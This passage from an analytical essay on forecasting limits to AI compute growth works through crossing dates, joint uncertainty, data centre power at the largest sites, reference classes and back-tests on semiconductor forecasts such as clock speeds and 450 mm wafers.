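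With growth rates for demand and supply, the forecaster can calculate each date when demand would overtake supply. The range around each date should mostly reflect uncertainty about growth, which affects the date more than uncertainty about the ceiling does. To measure this uncertainty for the largest AI sites, Epoch AI ran 1,000 simulations that randomly shifted each data centre's estimated size and opening date. The fitted growth in computing capacity ranged from 2.3x to 5.1x a year, with a central estimate of 3.3x. A tenfold increase would take 2.8 years at 2.3x and 1.4 years at 5.1x.

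A crossing date assumes that somebody keeps buying until the supply runs out. The fifth step tests that assumption, because those who pay for growth often don't profit from it. Toolmakers knew this when chip makers asked them for 450 mm equipment.

Lead times show which projected dates people can still change. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* estimates that data centers take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to 1 GW of power. If a shortage is one year away, most of the supply that could prevent it is already under construction. How much the end of the trend would matter depends on what substitutes are available.

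The test for a projection needs to be agreed on in advance because both sides of an argument can claim an ambiguous result. According to Epoch AI, quarterly additions of AI computing capacity grew roughly 6x in 2023 and have grown about 2.5x a year since 2024. There is some evidence of further slowing, but it isn't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's new Rubin chips appear in the sales figures. Two people who disagree about the trend could agree now to check whether growth stays below 2x for a full year after Rubin sales begin.

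### Why the first date must come from joint draws

Suppose two constraints are each expected to bind in four years, with a standard deviation of one year. It's tempting to conclude that growth will probably last four years. But growth slows as soon as either constraint binds, and the earlier of two uncertain dates is on average earlier than each of them. If the dates are independent and normally distributed, the expected first date is

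4 − 1/√π ≈ 3.4 years.

The chance that at least one constraint binds within three years rises from 16% with one constraint to 29% with two and 50% with four. With four constraints, the median time until the first one binds is therefore 3.0 years.

To find the first binding date in a real case, a forecaster draws a random value for every uncertain growth rate and supply, calculates all the crossing dates from those values, and records the earliest. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a distribution for that date. The draws have to be joint because the crossing dates share some causes. For instance, faster demand growth brings every crossing forward, so each round should use the same demand growth for all the inputs.

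The effect is smaller when the dates share causes. If each pair of dates has correlation ρ, the gap between four years and the expected first date is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

| Number of constraints | Independent dates | Correlation of 0.5 | Dates that move together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.0 years | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 2 | 3.4 years | 3.6 years | 4.0 years |
| 4 | 3.0 years | 3.3 years | 4.0 years |

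Forecasters can often ignore a constraint with a later central date, but not if that date is very uncertain. Suppose one constraint is expected to bind in four years, with a standard deviation of one year, and a second is expected to bind in six. If the second date also has a standard deviation of one year, the expected date at which either constraint first binds barely moves, from 4.0 to 3.95 years. If the second date has a standard deviation of three years, the expected date falls to 3.5 years, because the second constraint has a fair chance of binding early.

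The chip and power limits on training runs are close enough together that the first is expected to arrive before the central date for either one. The earlier estimates put the chip limit at around 2029 or 2030 and the limit on a single site's power between autumn 2029 and mid-2031. If we take the middle of each range and assume independent errors with a standard deviation of 18 months, the first limit is expected in early 2029, about half a year before the earlier of the two central dates.

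### Do higher prices solve the shortage?

A common objection to crossing dates is that rising prices ease shortages. When an input runs short, its price rises, which makes new supply profitable and gives buyers a reason to use less. The crossing formula leaves this out, so its dates tend to be too early.

The reply works well for electricity. Epoch AI expects the infrastructure that powers the chips in a training run to cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030. If that infrastructure doubled in price, the combined cost would rise by 29%, from 1.4 to 1.8 times the cost of the chips, and a developer with valuable work for the chips would probably pay the increase.

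But higher prices only help if they can bring in more supply in time. No amount of money would have reduced the leakage current of a transistor in 2004. Electricity supply is easier to expand, but the most recent American power stations above 3 GW took around five years to build, so a station like these couldn't relieve a shortage two years away.

Growth may slow even if suppliers respond strongly to rising prices. In the hypothetical example from the first section, demand started at 1% of supply and grew 4x a year while supply grew 1.3x, so demand reached supply after 4.1 years. If suppliers foresaw the shortage and expanded 2x a year from the start, demand would reach supply after 6.6 years. Growth would then fall from 4x to 2x a year, rather than to 1.3x, unless buyers found ways to need less.

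### A live case: power at the largest AI site

A projection of when the largest AI site will reach 10 GW of total power, including cooling, makes a good test because the data are recent and no one yet knows the outcome. New Carlisle had about 1.24 GW in November 2026. The record for a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is 2.3x a year.

Splitting the quantity into its inputs gives nearly the same rate. Dividing the 3.3x growth in computing capacity by 1.4, for the 40% yearly efficiency gain in Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, gives 2.4x. The older efficiency estimate of 28% would give about 2.6x and move the 10 GW date around four months earlier.

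Epoch AI judged in 2024 that a single local network was unlikely to exceed 10 GW by 2030, because 10 GW is close to the projected demand of all the data centres in Northern Virginia. The United States has about 1,200 GW of generating capacity, so the limit is on how much power can be brought to one place. Planned campuses at the time went up to 5 GW. The table includes a 30 GW ceiling in case the 10 GW estimate is much too low. The table's fastest growth rate comes from the upper end of Epoch AI's simulations, adjusted for efficiency.

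| Growth in record power | Reaches 5 GW | Reaches 10 GW | Reaches 30 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6x a year (fast end of the simulations) | late 2027 | mid-2028 | spring 2029 |
| 2.3x a year (since mid-2024) | summer 2028 | spring 2029 | autumn 2030 |
| 1.7x a year (sites under construction) | mid-2029 | autumn 2030 | late 2032 |

On the recent trend of 2.3x growth a year, raising the ceiling from 10 to 30 GW delays the date of reaching it by only 1.3 years. A 1.4-fold error in New Carlisle's power, about the size Epoch AI expects, would shift the dates by five months. Slower growth of 1.7x a year would delay the 10 GW date by more than either of these changes.

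Lead times make spring 2029 look too early and autumn 2030 more believable. Even Fairwater Wisconsin, the largest planned site in Epoch AI's ranking, should have only about 2.7 GW of total power in the second quarter of 2028. The record would have to nearly quadruple to reach 10 GW a year later. A developer could still start a larger site now and finish it within two years, but the new power station it would need takes longer to build.

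A projection can also be checked against what it would cost. Colossus cost about $7 billion for 300 MW, or $23 billion per gigawatt, and the projection by Pilz and colleagues for 2030 implies nearly the same cost per gigawatt. The hardware for a 10 GW site would therefore cost about $230 billion, a third of what the hyperscalers were expected to invest in 2026. In June Epoch AI found that the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter. Companies can borrow the difference, but lenders and shareholders then have a say in how long the growth continues.

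Local electricity customers may object too. When Amazon sought 960 MW from a nuclear plant next to its Pennsylvania data centre, two utilities tried to limit the company to the 300 MW it already bought. They argued that the deal avoided costs that other grid users have to share.

It's also unclear how much anyone would gain from putting 10 GW in one place, since developers can spread a training run over several sites. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a 10 GW run across a dozen sites spread over thousands of kilometres. The article predicts that developers will build multi-gigawatt sites before they turn to this method. The record for power at one site could therefore stall without slowing the growth of training runs, much as parameter counts stalled in 2022.

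Epoch AI expects no site to have meaningfully more computing capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, so a flat record until then would not by itself show a break in the trend. It expects a return to trend around the end of 2027, when QTS Cedar Rapids and Meta's Hyperion reach the equivalent of 3.5 million and 3.7 million H100s, respectively.

Calling this a "return to trend" is generous. The fitted line reaches just over 5 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, and Hyperion would be about 30% below it. If Epoch AI's 90% prediction range is symmetrical on a logarithmic scale, its lower edge would be about 3.6 million at that point, so Hyperion would barely be inside the range. By April 2028 the lower edge would be nearly 5 million. A reasonable test is whether any site exceeds 5 million H100-equivalents by April 2028. None of the record-holders that Epoch AI projected in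 June would pass, so based on its list of sites, the old trend probably ends by then.

### Past technologies as a reference class

A forecaster can test a projection against a reference class, a set of similar past cases, by asking how fast and for how long those cases grew. The forecaster doesn't need to understand every input to do this. In its 2024 study, Epoch AI compared the 4x annual growth in training compute with the peak growth of three other technologies.

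| Technology | Peak growth | Period | Total growth over the period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mobile phone adoption | 2x a year | 1980–1987 | 128x |
| Solar capacity installation | 1.5x a year | 2001–2010 | 38x |
| Human genome sequencing | 3.3x a year | 2008–2015 | about 4,300x |

The comparison suggests that 4x annual growth in training compute is extraordinary, but not that it must end soon. Six more years at that rate would multiply training compute by about 4,100, roughly what genome sequencing achieved in seven years. Site power is growing 2.3x a year, faster than phones or solar did at their peaks. If it slowed to the growth rate of phones, the largest site would reach 10 GW in late 2029. At the growth rate of solar, it would reach 10 GW in early 2032.

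Solar is probably the closest match for site power, because both require heavy construction and a grid connection. Genome sequencing grew so fast largely because each genome became much cheaper to sequence. But with only three cases, the answer depends on which one is chosen as the match. The periods were also chosen to show growth at its peak, so a forecaster can't use them to estimate how often such growth ends early. Epoch AI's later study of robot production, listed in its research on AI scaling, combines reference classes with factory construction times and component supply, which seems more useful than reference classes alone.

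### An economic model that recommends $25 trillion

*GATE* (2025) tries to calculate who would invest, and how much, instead of extending a trend. The model, which runs on Epoch AI's website, has three parts. The first converts investment into effective compute, meaning computation adjusted for better algorithms. The second models how that compute automates work tasks, and the third calculates how automation changes economic output, consumption and further investment. Since the extra output can pay for more compute, the model can include a feedback loop that a crossing date leaves out.

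In an essay Epoch AI published in 2025, its own staff described one of the GATE model's results as dubious. In the model, the optimal choice was to invest $25 trillion in AI immediately, about a quarter of the world's annual output. The hyperscalers planned to spend less than 3% of that $25 trillion in 2026.

According to the essay, the model gives little weight to real investors' uncertainty about returns, or to the years that data centres and fabs take to build however much money is available. Investors and chip makers reacted with disbelief when Sam Altman tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure in early 2024, even though that was less than a third of the supposedly optimal sum.

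GATE is still useful for showing which assumptions matter. A user can change one, such as how hard the last tasks are to automate, and see how investment responds. GATE is designed to simulate scenarios, so it produces a scorable forecast only when someone commits to a particular set of inputs.

### Scoring the experts

Expert panels can consider factors that no model includes, but their predictions are often too vague to score. At an industry meeting in April 2014, a panellist from the chip designer ARM said that FinFETs, transistors with a raised fin that carries the current, looked good down to the 10 nm node. He thought they might reach their limits at 7 nm but would probably still work there, and that a different design was possible at 5 nm. TSMC used FinFETs through its 3 nm node and replaced them at 2 nm. The panellist was too pessimistic by at least one node, but he hedged so much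 that it is hard to score his prediction as wrong.

Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies*, which reported on the meeting, compared several older predictions with their outcomes.

| Prediction | Outcome by 2014 |
|---|---|
| Printing circuits with light is finished (1977, and again in 1986) | Still the standard method |
| Memory will fill 94% of a chip by 2014 (roadmap, 2000) | Designers found many uses for extra logic |
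| The share of working chips will keep falling at each new node (about 2004) | Five nodes later, 28 nm gave good yields |
| Processors will run at 30 GHz by 2010 (Gelsinger, 2002) | Still under 8 GHz |

The yield forecast failed because it extended the fall in yield as a single quantity, an error that the second step of the procedure could have revealed. Yield depends on the number of layers in a chip and the defects in each layer. Manufacturers added layers more slowly than before while reducing the defects per layer.

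Famous mistakes show that experts err in both directions, so a rule such as "engineers are too pessimistic" would have made the clock speed forecast worse. A collection of such mistakes can't show how often experts are wrong.

The article miscalculates exponential growth, which is easy to do. It says that clock speeds had doubled nearly every 18 months and that continuing this trend to 2010 would give approximately 10 GHz. Doubling every 18 months for eight years is a 40-fold increase, which would take the 2.4 GHz processors of April 2002 to nearly 100 GHz. Gelsinger's projection of 30 GHz therefore already assumed a considerable slowdown.

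### Clock speeds, with the knowledge of 2001

Anyone who runs the procedure on an old forecast already knows the outcome and can easily pick the facts that point to it. The only protection is to use sources from before the test date and keep the calculation simple.

The sources on clock speeds are excellent. In 1999, Borkar published his scaling calculations, and Gelsinger's colleague Fred Pollack showed a chart comparing the heat of processors with that of a hot plate, a nuclear reactor, a rocket nozzle and the surface of the sun. Gelsinger's figure was explicitly a prediction, while the roadmap's 11.5 GHz for 2010 was a target.

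Rearranging the power formula turns clock speed into a product of inputs:

f = P / (a · C · V²).

By Borkar's figures, each generation that doubled the clock speed also raised heat per square millimetre about 1.9-fold. If heat per square millimetre had to stay constant, the clock speed could rise only by a factor of 2/1.9, or 5%, per generation. Five such generations would have raised clock speeds from the 1.5 GHz of Intel's processor in 2000 to 1.9 GHz in 2010.

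Better cooling and larger heat sinks could raise the limit. Doubling the power a processor could use would raise the forecast to 3.8 GHz, and tripling it would raise the forecast to 5.8 GHz. To reach 20 GHz, the bottom of Gelsinger's range, a processor of the same size would need about ten times the power. Starting from Borkar's 100 watts, that is about 1,000 watts in a desktop computer.

The remaining steps don't make his forecast more credible. Engineers had been working on new insulators since the mid-1990s and still had none in production, so a replacement for CMOS due on sale by 2010 would already have been visible in laboratories. Gelsinger had himself listed an available substitute, which was to put several processors on one chip. A new generation of chips that used more power with hardly any gain in clock speed would have been a useful sign of a break in the trend.

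The procedure would have rejected 20 to 30 GHz and given a range of about 2 to 6 GHz, which includes the 3.33 GHz that Intel reached. It would have been less accurate about the date, because the crossing formula put the power limit in 2000, four years before clock speeds stalled.

### Wafers of 450 mm, with the knowledge of 2008

In 2008 the roadmap still scheduled 450 mm production for 2012, only one year later than it had in 2003, so nobody could yet see the long series of postponements that later made the target look hopeless.

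Crossing dates don't help much here, because nothing was about to run out and Watanabe and Kramer had already judged the crystals feasible. But lead times rule out 2012. The change to 300 mm had taken seven years of definitions and pilot production, and the 2003 roadmap allowed eight years for developing larger wafers, so a serious start in 2008 would have led to production in 2015 or 2016.

Asking who must pay would have exposed the larger problem, which was that the toolmakers had paid for most of the last change and stood to sell fewer tools after this one. A forecaster in 2008 could have seen from public information that somebody would have to compensate them. The forecaster could also have worked out from the size of a scanner's exposure field, published in 2001, that printing costs would hardly fall.

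Chip makers had obvious alternatives to 450 mm wafers, since they could build more 300 mm factories and keep shrinking transistors. Before believing the projection, a forecaster should have waited for a firm, funded order for a complete set of 450 mm tools. A forecaster who followed these steps would have replaced "2012" with "not before 2015, and only if chip makers pay the toolmakers".

That would still have been too optimistic, and no one in 2008 could have foreseen TSMC's fear of losing engineers to the project. The economics also worsened. By 2014, according to Semiconductor Engineering, tools that process by area accounted for 80% of a wafer's cost. If those costs grow with area and the others rise 1.3-fold, the larger wafer saves only 8%.

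### A test on a trend that continued

Both back-tests concern trends that failed, so a procedure that rejected every forecast would have passed them. Transistor counts test the procedure on a trend that continued. In 2001 the roadmap's red cells seemed to block further shrinking by 2003, and a forecaster who stopped after the fourth step would have wrongly predicted a halt.

The later steps give reasons to doubt a halt. Chip makers would pay for smaller transistors and expected to profit from them. Researchers had been working on new insulators for years, and designers could also make chips larger or put several in a package. The procedure would probably have given a wide range of dates and no confident prediction of a halt. It would not have identified stretched silicon as the answer, but a forecaster who listed the substitutes would have known that the red cells covered only some of the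 ways to keep improving chips.
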